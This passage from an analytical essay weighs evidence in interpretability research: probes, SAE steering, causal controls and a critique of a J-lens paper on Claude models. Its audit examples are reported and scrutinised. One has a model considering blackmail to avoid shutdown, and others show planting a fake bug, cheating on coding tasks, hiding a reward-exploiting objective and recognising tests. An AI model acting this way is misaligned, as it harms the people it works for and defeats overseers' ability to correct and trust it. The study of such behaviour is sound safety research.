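in every training domain, and zero in a new domain whose difference is at right angles to the rest. They mention a similar possibility themselves, that the general directions are combinations of specific ones, and warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. The way to find out is to leave one domain out of training completely and test on it. Held-out statements from the training domains can't answer this question.

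They also report that transfer is almost perfectly predictable from the geometry of the probes. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, and a version that takes into account how much the test activations vary along each dimension explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

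Since $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the target domain and is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores correlate highly with it must also do well, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. The measure also can't replace a test on the target domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain.

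Training a model further can undo a confirmed result. FLEED probes (without the ethical statements) reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This comparison used much stronger regularisation than the main experiments. In the two pairs of Qwen models, the probes for sycophancy and other truths diverged only under the stronger regularisation, so the effect is less certain there. Still, a researcher who validates a monitor on a base model should test it again on the chat model.

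### SAE features and simpler probes on many datasets

Whether one type of probe is better than another can also depend on the dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing with SAEs, reports scores that range from 0.55 to 0.86 on one dataset but are all at least 0.99 on another. A researcher who used only the second dataset would find no difference worth reporting, but might find a large one on the first.

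In *AXBENCH*, the broadest comparison of methods here, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, trained the methods other than SAEs on 144 examples per concept, and tested every method on about 72 new ones. The average AUROC was 0.942 for concept vectors, 0.940 for linear classifiers and 0.695 for the SAE features whose labels named the concepts.

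Much of the gap between SAEs and concept vectors is due to the labels, because a feature that detected the concept well often had a different label. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples, the test AUROC rose to 0.917. Concept vectors still did better, but the gap shrank from 0.247 to 0.025.

A classifier that only counts words, without reading any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. It may have done so partly by distinguishing the two models' writing, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary passages without it. The test set limits this problem by also including harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. Still, an AUROC of 0.94 on this benchmark is a modest achievement, because word counts do nearly as well and the test passages come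 from the same generators as the training passages.

### How steering and ablation work

A new domain can't tell us whether the model uses the concept. For that, the researcher has to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector $v$ to the activation at one layer, usually at every token, and lets the model continue from there:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ can be negative, which pushes the model away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction. With $\hat v$ as the vector scaled to length 1,

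$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

so that $h' \cdot \hat v = 0$. If typical activations are far from zero along $\hat v$, it is better to set the projection to its average, because zero would itself be an unusual value.

For an SAE feature, researchers often fix the feature's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. The SAE rebuilds the model's activation imperfectly, so they also add back the part it missed. If the feature's activation was $z_f$ and its direction is $d_f$, the result is

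$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

This is steering along $d_f$, and $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature's contribution.

Steering and ablation can lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses a direction. Adding a vector may make a model more likely to write sad stories even if the model never uses that direction when it writes sad stories on its own. Removing a direction that the model does use may change nothing if another part of the model carries the same information.

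**Controls.** Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes, so the researcher needs to compare the concept vector's effect with that of other vectors of the same length at the same layer. Random vectors are the usual choice, but they are a weak comparison. The activations in Ying and colleagues' data have 8,192 dimensions but effectively vary along fewer than 100. A random vector has on average at most $100/8{,}192 \approx 1.2\%$ of its squared length in those dimensions, or about 11% of its length. A concept vector is a difference between averages of real activations, so most of it probably lies in those dimensions. Its component there may be nine times as long as that of a random vector with the same total length.

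Vectors for unrelated concepts are therefore a better control. The researcher computes them in the same way, from the same number of examples, and scales them to the same length. A "fear" vector should make the model write about fear more than a "pigeon" vector does. It should also affect writing about fear more than writing about unrelated subjects. With 19 control vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a claim about many concepts needs more control vectors.

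Ying and colleagues' causal test shows why controls matter. They added truth directions to Llama-8B at layer 15 and measured how much the model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. The paper describes no random or unrelated directions for comparison, so effects this small may come from disturbing the model rather than from truth. The team says the interventions changed the model's confidence but didn't reliably flip its answers. The general direction could still be useful for a monitor, which only has to detect falsehoods.

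### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

Wu and colleagues tested steering as well as detection. They steered the models while these answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

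so an answer that mentions nothing but the concept and ignores the instruction gets zero. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the ten instructions, and scored it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Concept vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
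| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear classifier is among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Its weights only need to separate the two groups, and the directions that do this may have little effect on the model's output. Choosing SAE features by AUROC greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

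Later studies have got better steering from SAEs by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects them by an "output score", which measures their effect on what the model writes, and reports nearly three times the steering score that Wu and colleagues found. With features selected this way, SAEs did better at layer 31 than every other method that steers through activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best one's score. The paper also found that most features are good at either detecting a concept in the input or affecting the output, and only a few are good at both.

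A filter can raise the average score by dropping the concepts that work badly, so its score needs to be reported with the share of concepts it keeps. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, averaging scores over different shares. A filter that combines evidence about input and output scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. This is hard to reconcile with a threefold improvement. The benefit of the output score therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting, although this comparison covers only one layer of the smaller model.

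Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature active on posts tagged "baseball", for example, might get that label. These features steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but less well overall than prompting. They sensibly left layer 17 and four of the 11 forums out when tuning the method.

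But Jørgensen and Hansen's method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they could steer towards whichever tags the SAE matched well. Wu and colleagues had to steer towards concepts from a fixed sample. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is evidence that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept someone needs. Prompting worked better than SAE steering in both studies, so it is the better choice for a researcher who only wants a model to write about a topic such as baseball.

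### The coffee feature and the coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's demonstrations of SAE features on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with 32,768 features each, and reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee texts in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

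Other features' labels did not hold up. One feature in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". It presumably got its label because its top examples were about coffee. When the team steered strongly against the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". This intervention corrected the label, but steering only with prompts about drinks would have seemed to confirm it.

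The results also depended on steering strength. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at strengths 6 and 8. With a pigeon feature, however, the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength tried.

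Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. For each feature, the team chose ten terms that best fitted its label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. Only two of the five features were more active than the other four on the terms chosen for them. Another feature, labeled as being about climate change, was active on over 96% of all tokens.

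Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative test and offer these cases as a caution. Their examples refute the claim that a label reliably predicts what a feature does, but we can't estimate from them how often labels fail. Some of the steering failures may also be due to chance. The team used one random seed throughout and generated short continuations, so the change from baseball to soccer may be one that any small disturbance could cause. Repeating the prompt with 100 seeds, and with unrelated vectors of the same length, would show whether it is.

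### Causal tests against p-values

There is a strong case for preferring interventions to p-values. A p-value for a probe's score concerns only the association between activations and labels, and with enough texts a quirk of the dataset will have as small a p-value as the concept itself. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between concept vectors and linear classifiers as detectors, yet the concept vectors steered more than twice as well. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't have revealed this difference, because it doesn't appear in the detection scores. Ronge and colleagues point to a similar result from Anthropic, where an estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing the feature much better than its activation did.

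An intervention also protects against being misled by selection. Suppose a researcher tests 200 directions and picks the one with the highest score for "tennis". If that score was high only by chance, there's no reason to expect that adding the direction to new activations will make the model write about tennis. If the model does so far more often than it does with control vectors, luck in the original search is a very unlikely explanation.

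This protection disappears if the researcher also searches over interventions. Suppose that an irrelevant vector leads to a mention of tennis in 1% of continuations. Someone who tries ten layers and 14 strengths on a single prompt gets 140 continuations. If these are independent, the chance that at least one mentions tennis is

$$1 - 0.99^{140} \approx 76\%.$$

A paper that prints this continuation next to the unsteered one will look persuasive, but readers won't see the other 139. Ronge and colleagues suspect that published demonstrations tend to show the most successful features and leave the share of failures unclear.

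Even a real effect can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With a vector four times as long as a typical activation, the model was right 89.6% of the time when they added it at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. They acknowledge that they chose the main setting after looking at the full range of results, and they report both figures. A reader who saw only the layer 0 figure would think the ability much more robust than it is.

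Averages can hide a different kind of failure. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note on a research forum, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for a grammatical task but mattered only for one of two word orders. It also describes a steering vector for support of gun rights whose average effect rose smoothly with strength, although it pushed a substantial fraction of examples in the wrong direction. If a vector raises the score by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%, the average effect is

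$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The p-value for this average could be tiny even though the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on two prompts in five, so researchers should report the share of prompts on which the effect reverses. Looking for a subgroup in which the vector always works would bring back the selection problem, according to a discussion under the note.

Interventions, like probes, need to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them. Wu and colleagues' split leaves only five scored instructions per concept at each layer. That is enough to compare methods over 500 concepts, but far too few to show that the vector for any one concept works.

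## Concept readings reported for deployed models

When an AI company publishes concept readings from the activations of a model that outsiders can only chat with, outsiders can't repeat the search and have to judge it from the report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read words out of the activations of several Claude models that Anthropic had released. Their paper includes both hand-picked readouts and counts over many prompts, and the counts are much better evidence.

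### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats all layers as if they used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the differences between them. It measures how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activations at that position and all later ones, and averages this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

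It then gives every token in the vocabulary a score,

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that an activation would, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later.

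Like the logit lens, the method needs no list of concepts, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But it returns only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" in one transcript. In an appendix, the team extends the method to about 12,700 common words, including those that take several tokens. A few of these words ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so the team removed them from the vocabulary, which they say works well but isn't a principled solution.

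### Why a striking word needs a selection rule

The team reads 25 evenly spaced layers and finds meaningful words mainly in the 14 that lie between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Suppose a researcher looks at the top ten tokens at each of these layers for a transcript of 1,000 tokens. That makes 140,000 entries. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the lens returned them at random, each token would appear

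$$\frac{140{,}000}{100{,}000} = 1.4$$

times on average. A researcher interested in 30 words about deception would find about 42 appearances of them in pure noise.

Real readouts are far from random, but words can appear merely because they are related to the text. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. Several alarming words in one readout may therefore reflect a single idea. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the team's estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once. In lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one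 or two at any layer.

A selection rule specifies which words, layers, positions and ranks count, and the researcher applies the same rule to comparison texts. One of the paper's figures uses such a rule. The team asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, then listed the 20 tokens whose frequency in the readouts rose most compared with prompts on other subjects. "Thinking" was among the top ten at 58% of combinations of position and layer, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. These words aren't surprising given the prompt, but readers can tell why the figure includes them.

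The team also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then checked which tokens became more common in its readouts when it wasn't interrupted. Another figure lists the 20 *ethics and reflection* tokens that increased most, so every token on the list is about ethics or reflection by construction. In the text, the team reports that a "substantial number" of the tokens that rose most were of this kind, but doesn't give the share.

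The effect on behaviour is better evidence. On a test of whether the model admits fabricating a software bug, the training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 ethics-related tokens raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, the removal raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase may be unrelated to the training. The paper doesn't report what happens after removing 176 other vectors whose tokens became equally common.

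### Readouts chosen as examples

Some readouts come from six scenarios in Anthropic's safety audits. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model reads about the affair, the lens shows "leverage" and "scandal". Just before it replies, the lens shows "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug in some code and decides to plant one. "Panic" appears at the comma where it changes course, and "fake" appears at the word "add".

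Gurnee and colleagues say they read the blackmail transcript at selected positions. They don't say how they selected the positions, how many scenarios they examined, or how often words like "panic" appear in transcripts where nothing goes wrong. They interpret the words in the blackmail case as the model considering coercion. This may be right, but "murder" could also appear only because it is associated with "threat". Comparing these readings with those from a version of the emails in which the executive plans to shut down some other system would help to separate the two explanations, but they report no such comparison.

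The team has sensible reasons for printing examples. They want readers to develop an intuition for what the lens returns, and they provide interactive displays for inspecting other layers and positions. They also propose the lens as a way to flag transcripts for human review with few resources, and an example can show what a reviewer would see. They warn that the top words at some positions made no sense to them and that they haven't studied this systematically, but a reviewer would need to know how often it happens.

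Dehaene and colleagues, whom Anthropic invited to comment, are less cautious about the examples, and read them as "clear indicators" that the model has access to a space for covert deliberation. They also mark which analyses the team added after the first draft of their commentary, which most papers don't report. In that draft, they asked for a test of whether a concept enters the J-lens readout abruptly as the evidence for it grows. The team then mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. Early layers followed the mixture smoothly, while later ones switched sharply from one country to the other. Because the commentators asked for the test before the team ran it, the result deserves more weight than a pattern someone noticed afterwards, although nobody preregistered the test.

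### Swapping one word for another

The paper's strongest evidence comes from interventions whose success the team counted over whole sets of prompts. To swap a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, they put the two J-lens vectors into a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, and use its pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ to compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^\dagger h$. They then exchange the two numbers and leave the rest of the activation alone:

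$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the entries of $c$. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answers 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt.

The team repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. They drew each replacement at random from the same category, so they couldn't pick the ones that worked best. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

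They also checked how much the effect depends on the J-lens directions. For 90 such questions, they computed an ordinary concept vector for the intermediate step and split it into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part contained about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the relevant J-lens components at their original values. This test is fairer than using J-lens vectors alone because the concept vector was computed independently.

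Another experiment shows how much the choice of example can matter. The team used 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as "the capital of France is", and made 12 swaps in each. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (40%) succeeded at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength. The example in the main text swaps France for China, and countries worked best, with 42 successes out of 48. None of the 48 number swaps succeeded at normal strength. Readers can see these differences because an appendix lists the result of every swap.

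### Counting words about deception and testing

Several of the paper's analyses count particular words, or remove their vectors, to find out whether a model is deceptive or knows that someone is testing it. The table lists what Gurnee and colleagues disclose about five of these analyses.

| Analysis | Words | Cutoff | Comparison | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" | Top 20 somewhere in the test prompts | The same model with nothing removed | The effect of removing 28 other tokens |
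| Model that learned to cheat on coding tasks | "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants | Top 10 | A model without this training | How and when the team chose the words |
| Model with a hidden objective | "reward" and "bias" | Top 25 | A model without the objective; the logit lens | Which other words they considered |
| Forbidden thoughts | "damn" and words starting with "fail" | Top 5 | The opposite instruction; the base model | Whether they chose the words before seeing readouts |
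| Evaluation-awareness score | "fictional" and "simulation" | None | 100 unrelated words; several validation tests | Why they chose these two words |

**Blackmail scenario.** The team removed the vectors for the 28 tokens and ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but Neel Nanda (2026) suggests in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that removing these vectors may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next.

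Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail in 7% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 52 would be about 2%. This assumes that the runs are independent and that those 52 are otherwise comparable to the altered ones.

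**Coding tasks.** The team compared four versions of a model on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted deception words at three positions. The untrained comparison model had essentially none where the response began with "I", while the others had many. The team also reported that none of the four versions showed a signal on other kinds of prompt. However, the words were already common in a version that had been trained only on documents about cheating on code and hadn't yet practised it. Those documents may have taught the model to associate coding with words like "fake", so the counts are weak evidence of an intention to deceive. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result either, because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect.

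**A hidden objective.** Researchers had trained another model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in those of the comparison model. Nanda finds this very impressive, since many researchers had taken a while to discover the objective. But the team already knew the objective and counted the two words that describe it. An auditor who didn't know it would see 25 words at each of 14 layers, including "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The result would be more convincing if such auditors could name the objective from the readouts. Nanda also warns that training a model to have one narrow objective may make it represent that subject all the time, which would make the objective easier to detect than in real cases.

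**Forbidden thoughts.** The team told models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Across 40 subjects, a word starting with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor a "fail" word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the subject. Under both instructions, a word could qualify at any copied token and any of the middle layers, so having many chances to qualify is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison doesn't establish that the words express frustration at failing, and the team acknowledges that they may be a response to the prohibition itself.

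### Combining two words into one score

The evaluation-awareness score is the average log-probability that the lens gives "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". It is less exotic than it sounds. For a token $w$ with row $u_w$ in the matrix $W_U$,

$$\log p_w = u_w \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) - \log Z,$$

and the normalising constant $Z$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels. What remains is

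$$s_\ell = (\bar u_{\text{test}} - \bar u_{\text{control}}) \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

averaged over the middle layers. At each layer, this is a projection onto a fixed direction, like the score of any concept vector, except that the team built the direction from words instead of example texts.

When a score averages two words, readers also can't tell which word changed it. In a separate experiment, the team found that "fictional" often ranks high when the assistant plays a character, so a role-play without any test could raise the score. They give a similar example, a conversation about works of fiction, and suggest that another language model could filter out such cases. They present the score only as a proof of concept.

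A validation test compared the J-lens score with a different method, which translates activations into sentences. That method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The J-lens score distinguished the 198 from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853, but this would be of limited practical use because flagged positions are so rare. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the 198 would also flag about 7% of the rest, or some 6,500 positions. Only about 1.5% of the positions above the threshold would be ones the comparison method had flagged. That method also makes errors, so some of the 6,500 might show real test awareness.

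Three further tests gave mixed but informative results:

- Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of prompts.
- Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use lowered the score on all eleven sets, and the change was statistically significant on eight.
- Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than its internal chats.

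The last result, that six evaluations didn't score above ordinary chats, is the most useful for anyone who wants a monitor. Either the model didn't recognise these evaluations as tests or the score failed to detect that it did, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The team also gave J-lens readouts to an AI agent that audits transcripts, and had it judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well as one that used the sentence-based method. On the other two it did clearly worse, scoring 4.5 out of ten against 10.0 on one and 6.0 against 9.9 on the other. The comparison favours the sentence-based method, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used it. The paper gives no separate results for false claims, so we can't work out how often the lens led the agent to accept one.

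### Nanda's review and replication

Nanda wrote his review at Anthropic's request and received an advance draft. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the finer claims regarding its structure, some of which he thinks may have other explanations or not hold for other models. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses and worse at confirming them. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, for instance, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested an explanation Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of on first reading. He also expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur.

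With two colleagues, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. Their results varied:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Distinct groups of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Holding a subject in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and typing errors | Replicated |
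| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Questions with an intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning rhymes; arithmetic | Failed |

The questions with an intermediate step matter most, because they are the basis of the paper's strongest experiments. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by a general "capital city" direction $k$. If $v_{\text{Paris}} = v_{\text{France}} + k$ and $v_{\text{Rome}} = v_{\text{Italy}} + k$, then

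$$v_{\text{Rome}} - v_{\text{Paris}} = v_{\text{Italy}} - v_{\text{France}}.$$

Swapping the countries would then push the model directly towards "Rome", even if it never used the country as a step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the explanation for Claude, but the Qwen results don't rule it out for that model.

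Nanda interprets the other weak results generously for the method. He counts the associations as a success because his test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked well when he looked at examples. For rhymes and arithmetic, he suggests that his team made a mistake or that Qwen is less capable. These explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the results, so they need new tests. He lists the failures, so readers can disagree with his verdict that the core claims replicated.

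His team also reports its own finding that four Chinese tokens with meanings like "what does this mean" often appeared in Qwen's readouts after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The test used six hand-picked prompts with 50 responses each, and the team adjusted the steering strength separately for each prompt. Removing the tokens' vectors instead had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and says he picked the printed responses by hand. He adds that a search for more tokens of this kind found nothing as exciting, so these four were the best result of a wider search.

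Outsiders can do the same kind of work on other open models. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, and in their tests a lens built from ten prompts beat the logit lens. Nanda built one from four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight high-end processors. A sceptic can therefore count how often "fraud" or "panic" appears in the lens output across thousands of harmless transcripts from an open model, but only Anthropic can do this for Claude.

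## Planning and reporting a study of several concepts

Readers of a probing study see only a few of the analyses the researchers could reasonably have run. Neuroscientists have measured how much the choice of analysis affects the results. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions under risk, and nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

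No two teams used the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%). At least four teams found support for each hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted a positive result for any of them could have got it with a workflow that a real laboratory uses.

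The teams agreed much better before they applied thresholds. In the largest group of similar analyses, the full statistical maps had average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. But across all teams, the median overlap between the areas they marked as active was at most 0.06. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, says that people who cite the study usually leave out the agreement between the full maps. The teams' answers varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold method and one definition of each region to all the maps, so differences in how the teams set thresholds don't fully explain the conflicting answers. Any cutoff can turn a small difference into opposite answers, so a probing study should publish the scores as well as the detections.

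The researchers also overestimated how often the teams would report a significant result. In a prediction market for people outside the teams, the average forecast was 69% of teams, but the true average was between 25% and 30%.

We can't assume the 20% figure holds for language models. Activations have no measurement noise from head movements, and anyone with the model's weights can recompute them exactly. But the 70 teams were given their data and hypotheses, while a researcher who probes for deception also has to define deception and collect the texts. Nobody seems to have asked dozens of teams to test whether a given model represents a given concept.

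Baumann and colleagues' experiments showed how much conclusions can depend on the model that labels the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

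Many-analyst projects may pick questions on which analysts are likely to disagree. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew 100 published studies at random and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, which is mildly encouraging for probing, where researchers control the inputs. However, the sample left out studies whose original results the project couldn't reproduce, so the true rate of agreement may be lower.

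### Registered reports and preregistration

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results*. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They think this gap could plausibly be explained by less publication bias and less inflation of false positives in registered reports. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, which would widen the gap even if ordinary papers were unbiased.

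I would expect a smaller drop for claims that a concept can be decoded. Many concepts are easy to decode from the words alone, so most results would still be positive even with unbiased reporting. The drop could be larger for claims that a model represents or uses a concept, but there are no registered reports here to compare.

Preregistration is a lighter version, in which researchers file a dated plan without a journal's commitment to publish. It is easier to fake in interpretability than in psychology, because someone with an open model can run the whole study in an afternoon before filing the plan, while a psychologist has to recruit participants. A plan is more credible if the confirmation texts don't exist yet when the researcher files it, or if another group withholds them until then.

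Some researchers preregister studies of language models. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether activations before a choice between two actions contain information about how the rejected action would have continued. The preregistered probe was correct on about 6 of 293 locked test pairs (accuracy 0.020), while a baseline using only the prompt text and the chosen action was correct on about 57 (0.195). The paper reports that the hypothesis was not met, but notes that this result applies to one instrument and doesn't show that the representation is absent. Without a fixed plan, the researchers could easily have kept trying probes until one beat the baseline.

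*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the representations of language and vision models, lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome. When a clear trend misses its preregistered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend. This seems the right way to report near misses.

Researchers disagree about what to do when a plan goes wrong. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) preregistered a forced-choice task, but the planned prompt format gave 50% accuracy with a bias towards one position. The study then added answer labels and the model's chat template, reported the failed format, and listed the change among its deviations. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which studies the software around a language model, has a stricter rule under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". It applied the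 rule to its own fourth study. The strict rule prevents researchers from excusing their deviations, but it downgrades every claim even when the deviation is small. A list lets readers judge each change themselves, taking into account that the new prompt format was adopted after the old one had failed.

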